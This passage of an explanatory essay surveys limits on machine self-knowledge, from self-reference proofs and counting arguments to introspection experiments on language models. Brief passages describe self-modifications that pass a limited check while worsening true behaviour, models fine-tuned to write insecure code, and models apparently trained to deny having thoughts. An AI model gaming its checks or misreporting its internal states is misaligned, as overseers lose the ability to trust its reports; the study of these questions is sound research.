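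Others give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their own properties. Schmidhuber also thought a realistic Gödel machine should treat its theorems as only probable, because physical hardware makes errors. In *Gödel Agent*, a more recent system inspired by his design, a language model rewrites the agent's own code, guided by objectives in its prompt instead of by proofs.

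### Infinite time and perfect deduction

No physical system meets the conditions for a knowing machine. Koellner points out that most logical truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so nothing could write them down.

The conflict between the two kinds of knowledge depends on this idealisation. A short program could print "2 + 2 = 4", then its own source code, labelled as such, and finally "both statements above are true". Everything it prints is true, and no contradiction follows because the program draws no further conclusions. Reinhardt's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a real system having true beliefs about both its code and its reliability. It also doesn't apply to a language model that sometimes contradicts itself, because such a model is neither factive nor perfectly logical.

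However, the limit also applies to a computer that has only finite time to derive theorems from consistent axioms. If the axioms don't imply that its software is sound, such a computer won't find a proof either.

A machine could have good evidence that its beliefs are true even without a proof. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that even if we could never prove that a rule produces only correct mathematics, we might know it "with empirical certainty" from enough examples. A theorem prover could likewise compare thousands of its past results with those of independent checkers and estimate how often it makes mistakes.

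A time limit can also make exact checks possible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate that should accept a change to an agent if and only if it improves the agent's behaviour. No gate is always right, because a variant of the contrary program is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Even a gate that tosses coins can't keep its chance of error at or below one third in every case. But if the agent's score depends only on a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many proposed changes, the gate can run them all and find an improvement whenever one exists.

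Such a gate can be right about every test and still let the agent get worse. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of changes that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. For instance, a program might do slightly better in the million steps that the gate checks and much worse afterwards.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and in practical time, even when the certificate covers only finite hardware configurations. A computer could in principle check a single small machine by going through all its possible states, but a certificate for finite machines of every size would have to cover infinitely many cases.

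## Can a system keep a complete record of its own running state?

A system can keep a complete record of its own memory only if the record is different for each state the memory can reach. This basic limit comes from counting, whereas the proofs about prediction and belief in the last two sections relied on self-reference.

### A three-bit memory

A memory of *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ states, while a record of *m* bits can have only 2ᵐ values. If *m* is smaller than *n* and the memory can reach all its states, some states must share a record, and nobody can tell those states apart from the record alone.

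If a memory has three bits and the last two serve as the record, there are eight possible states but only four possible records, so each record fits two states. The record 01, for instance, fits both 001 and 101.

The record becomes complete if the system never enters half of its states. Suppose the second bit always copies the first:

| Record (last two bits) | States it fits if all eight can occur | State it fits if the second bit copies the first |
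|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 100 | 000 |
| 01 | 001 or 101 | 001 |
| 10 | 010 or 110 | 110 |
| 11 | 011 or 111 | 111 |

The system has less usable memory, because only two of the three bits can now vary independently. Anyone who reads the last two bits knows their values and can infer the first, so the record doesn't need to contain a copy of itself and Royce's regress doesn't arise.

The copy also has to stay up to date. If the second bit copies the first one step late, it holds the first bit's previous value, which may differ from the current one. A laptop avoids this problem when it hibernates. It halts its programs, writes the contents of its memory to the disk and switches off. The copy is accurate because the memory doesn't change while it is being copied, but it takes up disk space and doesn't describe the rest of the disk.

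Adding a separate monitor doesn't remove the limit, because the monitor's memory is part of the system too. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) proves, for a general model of physical interaction, that no such added component can represent the system completely. It also concludes that a system cannot, in general, test its model of itself. In the three-bit memory, for example, if a fault changes 000 to 100, the record is still 00, and a reader who trusts the copying rule will wrongly infer that the first bit is 0.

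### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance.

The argument has two premises. The first is that anything the observer knows about the system must be recorded in the observer's state. The second is that the observer is only part of the system, so some different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state. Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, explains that the second premise is obvious for classical systems, because an observer that could distinguish every state would have to describe both its own state and everything else. If the observer is the last two bits of the three-bit memory, it can't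 distinguish 001 from 101, because both leave it in state 01.

*On the Inherent Incompleteness of Scientific Theories* (Mathen, 2004) describes Breuer's proof as a Gödel-like argument from self-reference. For a finite classical memory, however, a counting argument is enough to prove the result. The copying rule is one way for a system to avoid the theorem. It excludes one state from each indistinguishable pair, so the second premise no longer holds.

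The theorem doesn't prevent an outside observer from recording a system's complete state. An engineer can pause a program and save its entire memory on another computer. But the engineer, the program and the second computer form a larger system, and the theorem applies to anyone who tries to record that whole system from within it.

An observer could also treat its entire state as its record. That record is complete, but only because it is the state itself. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) asked what such an observer could learn about another system. In their model of classical particles with positions and momenta, an observer learns about an object by interacting with it.

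The result depends on what is known about the observer's state before the interaction. Suppose a one-bit register flips whenever the bit it measures is 1. If the register starts at 0, its final value equals the measured bit. If nobody knows its starting value, a final value of 1 could mean that it started at 0 and flipped, or that it started at 1 and didn't flip.

Gonda and colleagues proved that an observer whose record is its whole state can learn at most half of the object's variables, given only partial information about the starting state. In general, they found tighter limits on learning about the object's future than about its past. These limits come from the laws of their model, whereas Breuer's theorem doesn't depend on how the system changes over time.

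### Reliability, properties and voltages

Aerts (2018) used a diagonal argument in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* to reach a conclusion like Breuer's. His observer answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer depends only on the states of the observer and the thing observed. The observer must also be able to reverse its answers, because a "yes" is uninformative if the observer would have given it either way.

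Aerts then has the observer judge whether its own observations are reliable. In the reversed state, the answer has to be "no". But if that answer is correct, the observation was reliable, and the answer should have been "yes". Since Aerts treats reliability as part of the observer's state, he concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

This resembles the problem of a machine that can't know that all its beliefs are true. It doesn't stop a system from recording every bit of its memory correctly. Aerts notes that a second observer could confirm that the first is reliable, but would face the same problem about itself.

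*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses a generalised version of Cantor's theorem to suggest that no non-trivial system can express all its own properties. If every set of states counts as a property, the three-bit memory has 2⁸ = 256 properties, such as "exactly two bits are 1", but only eight states with which to express them. This doesn't prevent the memory from recording its state, because three bits are enough to specify the state, and the state determines which of the 256 properties hold.

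A perfect copy of a computer's bits still omits the exact voltage in each memory cell, because a cell counts as holding a 1 over a range of voltages. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) states this limit for any self-model with finitely many encodings, and attributes it to the loss of detail rather than to a logical paradox. Engineers design digital computers so that small differences in voltage normally don't affect the next step. A record of the bits can therefore be complete enough to continue the program, just as source code can be complete without describing the processor.

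### Why weights are easier to report than activations

A counting argument doesn't rule out self-description, because a network's weights don't change while it runs. The network can send its weights through a narrow channel a few at a time, and the first will still be correct when the last arrive.

A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits of weights. If its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A full list of the weights therefore takes at least roughly 7.5 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the model would need about 870 days to write it out.

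The model would only need to keep its place in the list, not the whole list, in its context window, and 33 bits, or two tokens, are enough to number 8 billion positions. The calculation shows only that the channel has enough capacity. The model must also have some way to produce the weights, and it probably couldn't memorise them, given the measured storage capacity per weight.

Activations are harder to list because every new token creates more of them. A typical model of this size has 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is about 2.1 million bits per token, not counting the calculations inside each layer. If each written token encodes 17 bits, listing the activations for one token takes about 123,000 tokens. Each of those adds another 2.1 million bits to the list, so the model falls further behind with every token it writes.

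This argument rules out a full listing, but a much shorter record can be complete. A transformer's activations follow from its weights and the text so far. Anyone who has both can recover the activations by running the model again, as long as the software and hardware round numbers the same way.

The model is therefore like the three-bit memory with the copying rule, because it uses only a tiny fraction of its conceivable states. The 2.1 million bits for one token could take 2^2,100,000 values, but there are at most about 2^17,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, and each text leads to only one set of activations. The text is a complete record of the running state for a reader who has the weights, and it is already in the model's context window.

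A complete record can still be hard to read. To find the value of one neuron in layer 20 from the text, the model would have to repeat its calculations up to that layer. To do this in writing, it would need its weights and a very large number of tokens, and each token would create new activations.

### What a transformer can read from its own earlier steps

Within a forward pass, information moves through the layers in one direction. Layer 10 can't use the results of layer 20, for example, because they don't exist yet. Later layers can monitor earlier ones and affect the next token accordingly, but the last layer's work goes unmonitored during that pass because no layer comes after it.

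Some of this work remains available after the pass ends, in the key-value cache. The cache stores results from every layer for each token, and attention reads them when the model processes later tokens. Layer 21 can therefore use what layer 20 passed on for an earlier token, but layers 1 to 20 can't read that result directly, because each layer reads only the results stored for that layer.

No layer above the last one stores its output, so that output can affect later passes only through the token that the software picks, which carries at most 17 bits. The store is also incomplete because many models keep fewer numbers for each layer than that layer passed on.

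Suppose a model answers "Paris" and then writes that it had also considered Lyon. If layer 15 represented Lyon while processing an earlier token, the layers above it could detect this and influence the later sentence. If only the last layer represented Lyon, no later pass could read that directly. The model could still infer from the text that Lyon was a plausible alternative, but it would not be reading its past state.

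Partial monitoring needs little storage. One bit can record whether an earlier layer detected a particular feature, and seven bits can hold a confidence score from 0 to 100. A model could keep a useful log of a few such quantities, much as the thermostat logs the temperature and the heater's status. Whether language models can detect these internal states is an empirical question.

### Networks trained to predict their own activations

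Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to output some of their own activations while also doing another task. They found that the networks became simpler.

Their first networks classified handwritten digits. Each had a hidden layer, between input and output, of 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The output layer gave a score for each of the ten digits and a prediction for the activation of every hidden neuron, so the largest network had 522 outputs. Training minimised a combined loss:

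```
loss = c × classification loss
     + s × average squared error of the predicted activations
```

The number *s* sets how much the self-predictions matter. The team tried values of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, trained each version ten times, and compared the results with those of networks that made no self-predictions. They ran similar experiments with ResNet-18, a larger network that sorted small colour pictures into ten categories, and with a network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

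The team measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the last layer. A narrower spread means that more weights are close to zero, so the network can practically ignore some of its inputs. The second was the *real log canonical threshold*, which reflects how many weights effectively matter. For example, if a network's results depend only on the sum of two weights, the two count as one. Before taking either measurement, the team removed the outputs for the self-predictions so that all the networks for a given task had the same structure.

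In all three tasks, the networks that predicted their own activations had a narrower spread of weights and a lower threshold. The threshold generally fell further as *s* increased. Accuracy barely changed for most of the digit networks, didn't improve for the pictures, and rose slightly for the film reviews.

The exceptions were the digit networks with 64 and 128 hidden neurons. When *s* was 20 or 50, they largely failed to learn the digits, and their threshold estimates became meaningless. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-prediction had too much weight for networks of that size.

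The evidence supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. The threshold is too hard to calculate exactly, so the team estimated it by random sampling and chose the sampling settings partly by looking at curves. A standard check on the sampling gave low values. The team thinks this happened because it kept the step size fixed.

The networks could become simpler because training could change the activations as well as the predictions. If a neuron has activation *a* and the output layer predicts it as *w* × *a*, the squared error is (*w* − 1)² × *a*². With *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the error is 1. Training can reduce it to 0.25 by raising *w* to 0.75, which improves the prediction, or by lowering *a* to 1, which shrinks the value being predicted.

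The digit networks didn't have to give anything up to record their activations, because they had one output for every hidden neuron. The output layer also received the activations it was supposed to predict, so it could have passed them straight through, as Gabor's self-replicating networks did with their weights. The counting argument still suggests an interpretation of the result, since a network with simpler activations has less to record, just as the three-bit memory could keep a complete record only by giving up some of its states. But the counting argument is about the number of different activation patterns, and the team measured the complexity of the weights.

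In later checks, the team found that the prediction layer moved towards simple copying but didn't reach it. They concluded that the networks had balanced self-prediction against their main task.

The networks may instead have mainly shrunk their activations, which would lower the error much as the zero quine does. The narrower weights are some evidence against this. If the activations had halved, the weights for the digit scores would have had to double to keep the scores the same. But the scores may have shrunk too, which needn't affect accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which score is highest. A comparison with networks trained simply to keep their activations small would help separate the explanations, but the 2024 study didn't include one.

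Premakumar and colleagues also propose that such networks should be easier for other systems to predict, which could help them cooperate. They didn't have a second network predict the first to test this.

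## How much do language models know about their own weights and behaviour?

Language models can learn to predict some of their own short answers, and they sometimes notice when an experimenter changes their activations. There is no comparable evidence about their weights. Zhang and colleagues' survey of research from 2022 to 2026 describes no test in which a language model states its own weights.

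### What a test of self-description would need

A small average error would not be enough to pass such a test. Most of a network's weights are close to zero, so a model could keep its errors small by answering "0.00" every time. It might also have learned from research papers how large the weights in each layer usually are.

The tester could rule out both explanations by comparing the answers with the weights of both the model and a twin, a model trained in the same way from a different random start. If the answers fitted the model's own weights no better than the twin's weights, they would contain only general knowledge about such networks. The tester would also have to keep the model from reading its weight file, because looking up the numbers would be self-inspection.

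### Predicting short answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked what the second character of its response would be. The model has to reply at once, without writing out the completion first.

At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour. On sets of tasks left out of this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

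A model could have improved just by learning general patterns in its behaviour from the examples. To check this, the team trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first:

| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
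| Llama 70B's sycophancy, such as changing its answer after "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

For short answers, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. But the advantage disappeared for sycophancy, and the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

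The trained models could also partly predict how likely their answers were, although their training examples had contained only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second character is "a" 70 per cent of the time, so a perfect self-prediction would give "a" a probability of 70 per cent. On a test with animals, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 8.7 percentage points for models trained to predict themselves, compared with 21.3 for models trained to predict another model and 23.0 for models without this training.

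In a further test, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o itself behaves. On prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later ones picking out its second letter. The model is predicting a different run, on a different prompt, so this doesn't conflict with the proof that a run can't simulate the whole of itself. But a single forward pass has to produce both the answer and the fact about it, so the answer must be available before the last layer.

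A model writes a story over hundreds of forward passes. One pass can't simulate them all, so the model would need a shortcut to predict something about the story. The team found no sign of such a shortcut. Their models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, or the length of a response.

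### Models without special training

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models without further training and found no such advantage.

Researchers measured each model's preferences in two ways, using pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". They calculated how much more probable the model made the first sentence than the second. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured the first. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model. Some of the models differed from each other only in their random initialisation.

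For the grammar test, the team analysed 294 pairs of sentences on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a twin's. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both measures usually favoured the grammatical sentence, so the models had understood the question.

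In a second test, models chose which of two words better continued a text, and the result was the same. It held even for random sequences of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer couldn't explain agreement between models. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2025 paper by Song and others with a similar finding about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Models could estimate their own temperature, but they estimated another model's equally well.

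The two studies' results largely agree for models without special training, since Binder's models also did poorly before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues object more to Binder's later results, saying that Binder's team didn't control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a twin of Llama might have predicted Llama's behaviour much better than GPT-4o did. The test with changed behaviour partly addresses this objection, because it compares GPT-4o with a slightly earlier version of itself. A stronger test would fine-tune a model and its twin on the same examples of the model's behaviour.

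The studies also tested for different information. Song's probabilities come from the last layer, and later passes have no access to that layer's output. A model therefore can't look up the probabilities it gave to the words of a sentence in its prompt, though earlier layers may hold similar information. For Binder's questions, it is enough that the model chose "Fuji" before the last layer.

### Habits acquired in fine-tuning

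In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and then asked them about themselves. According to Song and colleagues, models that had learned to write insecure code produced descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure". A model that describes its own tendencies in this way is making a general form of self-prediction.

Song and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the original training data may already have linked unsafe code with such remarks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) for which this explanation works less well. Plunkett's team fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated numbers for the importance of each factor. For instance, rent might count three times as much as distance when a model chooses a flat. The models later reported these numbers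 accurately, although no earlier text could have contained them.

An importance weight of this kind describes how a model chooses, and many different settings of the network's own weights could produce the same choices. A model can therefore report the importance of rent correctly without being able to state any of the network's weights. Plunkett's team also notes that the reports may come from facts stored during training rather than from the models monitoring their decisions as they made them.

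### Reporting activations

Models can give a correct answer and a wrong account of how they found it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, and others helped produce the exact answer. When asked how it had done this, the model described steps it hadn't used.

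Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models could learn from examples to report their own activations. They chose a direction, which is a way of combining a layer's activations into a single number, and labelled sentences 1 if this number was high and 0 if it was low. They showed a model a series of these labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one.

The models did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. They also did better with directions along which the activations varied a lot. However, they remained well below what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. The team concluded that models can report only a small part of their activations.

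Singh and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows even this much. One of its sentences describes telling a crying baby that you love her, and another replaces "love" with "hate". A model can label both correctly by judging whether the behaviour is moral, without consulting its activations. When the team instead used an arbitrary direction with no moral meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

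For the directions with high variation, simple classifiers given only the initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that models can monitor conflicts between what they have learned and what a prompt claims, but Singh's classifiers also matched or beat those results when given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

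No experiment of this type can fully rule out the input as an explanation. A model's weights and the text determine its activations, so any label based on those activations also follows from the text, even if the calculation is long. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the activations directly, so that they no longer follow from the text.

### Detecting an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concepts inserted into their activations. To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it processed "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the pattern to one layer's activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

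The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injection and then name the concept. If it had written the word first, it could have noticed the concept by reading its own output. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, a model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials without an injection.

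In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's previous answer, where it didn't belong. The model normally said that the word was an accident. If he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before that answer, the model accepted that it had intended the word. This suggests that models can consult stored results from earlier tokens, as the key-value cache allows.

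An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small models, where the injection raised the probability of "yes" just as much for a factual question whose right answer was no. In Opus 4.1, however, injections did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions.

Singh and colleagues proposed that models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B, which had done well on the original task, often reported these prompts as injections. When it could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, its accuracy was close to chance. The team couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used, because outsiders can't change those models' activations.

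Singh's team also summarises *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a study of 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. The study concludes that the models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works, mainly in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. By default, certain "gate" features in the later layers make the model answer no. When an injection disturbs the activations, features in the layers just after the injection respond by suppressing the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which would explain why a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept.

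The ability to detect an injection came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, the ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

The usual rates may also understate what models can detect. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They suspect that models learn during training to deny having thoughts.

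These experiments provide better evidence of self-monitoring than the labelled sentences, because the information about the injection could only come from the activations. But that information may be only that something is unusual, which is a single bit. Singh and colleagues require more than this to call it introspection. They point out that a program could reliably report changes by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size, without representing its own state in any richer sense.

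*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three open models could tell where in a text a concept had been injected. The models could learn to locate concepts, but they did worse than chance with random patterns of the same size, so size alone doesn't seem to explain the results. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can control their activations and found small effects in three of ten models when the text was fixed.

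The newest Claude model in Lindsey's study was Opus 4.1, and the later detection studies used open models such as Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. These studies can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### An introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues consider a much more complete form of self-knowledge. They turn the bounded self-simulator from the section on Kleene's theorem into a program that improves itself. After simulating itself, the program evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of its code, which runs next.

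Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines. By analogy, Zhang's team conjectures an *introspection threshold*, where a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it has a body that does the work, a description of that body, and an interpreter that can expand the description.

They support the conjecture with three theorems. The first is that any program of this kind can turn into any other program through a series of self-modifications. The proof uses a modification rule that goes through all possible texts in order, and an evaluator that accepts every one. But by their definition, each program has only one successor, which its rule determines. A program whose rule always returns the source code unchanged never becomes anything else, so the theorem is false as stated. It does hold if someone can choose the rule to suit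 the target.

The same gap affects the argument by Zhang's team that a program cannot guarantee any safety rule in its own source code, because some series of changes would rewrite the rule. A program will keep its safety rule if its modification rule never touches that part of the code. The argument does apply if someone else can replace the modification rule.

The second theorem states that a finite program that can make any change to any part of its code without outside help needs a description of itself. The proof uses the change that alters nothing. To make this change, the team argues, the program must output its whole source code. It can't contain a verbatim copy of that code, so it must generate the code from a description.

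This works if every change requires writing out a complete new program. A program that overwrites individual memory cells can make the empty change by doing nothing. Schmidhuber's 1993 network could change any weight by giving its address, without describing the others. The team's definition also requires that the program be able to modify itself after any change. No program meets this condition, because one possible change is to replace it with a program that stops. The theorem needs to be limited to changes that leave the program working.

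The third theorem, that no program can always tell whether a modification is an improvement, follows directly from Rice's theorem. The proof is sound, and it is why the self-improving program evaluates only a limited number of steps.

None of the theorems is about language models in particular. The team bases its judgement that current models have only "quasi-introspection" on experiments like those above. It rates models' knowledge of their own abilities as partial, their self-simulation as weak and their error detection as unreliable. This is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but the three structural reasons the team suggests for these limits are less convincing.

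### Can numerical weights describe themselves exactly?

The first reason is that weights are "numerical rather than symbolic". Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's description of its own weights can only be approximate, and that rounding errors would build up as each version describes the next. They think Kleene's theorem applies directly to the ordinary code around a model but not to the weights.

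On a digital computer, however, a stored weight is also a string of symbols. A common 16-bit format stores 0.15625 as `0011000100000000`. A program can copy these 16 digits repeatedly without rounding, because copying involves no arithmetic. A weight file is a very long string of such digits, so the weights and the code that runs them form a finite program to which Kleene's theorem applies. Norton's network, whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, reproduced itself exactly.

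Errors arise when a network has to compute its weights from what it has learned, as in Chang and Lipson's experiment, and they can grow over generations, as they did in Gabor's networks. These errors come from the way the networks produce their weights, so the team's concern is justified for trained networks that regenerate their own weights. It doesn't follow that every self-description of a network must be approximate.

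The second reason is that a forward pass has a fixed depth, whereas true introspection supposedly needs unlimited recursion. But the team's own self-simulator runs for a limited number of steps. The team also acknowledges that a model can carry out many more steps than one pass allows by writing intermediate text.

The third reason is that models' statements about themselves may only imitate human text. This is a serious problem for statements such as "I am uncertain about this answer". But Lindsey's injections changed what models said about their activations even though the prompt stayed the same, so at least some reports depend on the state they describe.

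### Improvement without knowing the weights

Zhang and colleagues point out that attempts at self-improvement usually stall after a few rounds, which they take as evidence that current systems are below the threshold. A missing self-description is only one possible cause. In their survey, they also blame unreliable feedback and the decline in quality when models train on their own output. They say this decline would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

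The conjecture also depends on what counts as the system. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent built on von Neumann's plan, with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a text that describes them. A language model writes new abilities for the agent, and a compiler checks them. Those that pass become part of the description, and the agent's descendants inherit them. The language model runs elsewhere and the agent treats it as a black box, so the description apparently includes the code that calls the model but not the model's weights. By Zhang's standard, this is only a partial self-description, because the model is part of the agent.

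An AI agent could still pass on improvements through the code and data that developers use to train its successor. Schmidgall's programs could also pass on improvements, although every new network started from random weights. A language model would not need to know its own weights to contribute in this way, even if Zhang's conjecture is right about systems that must rewrite themselves without outside help.
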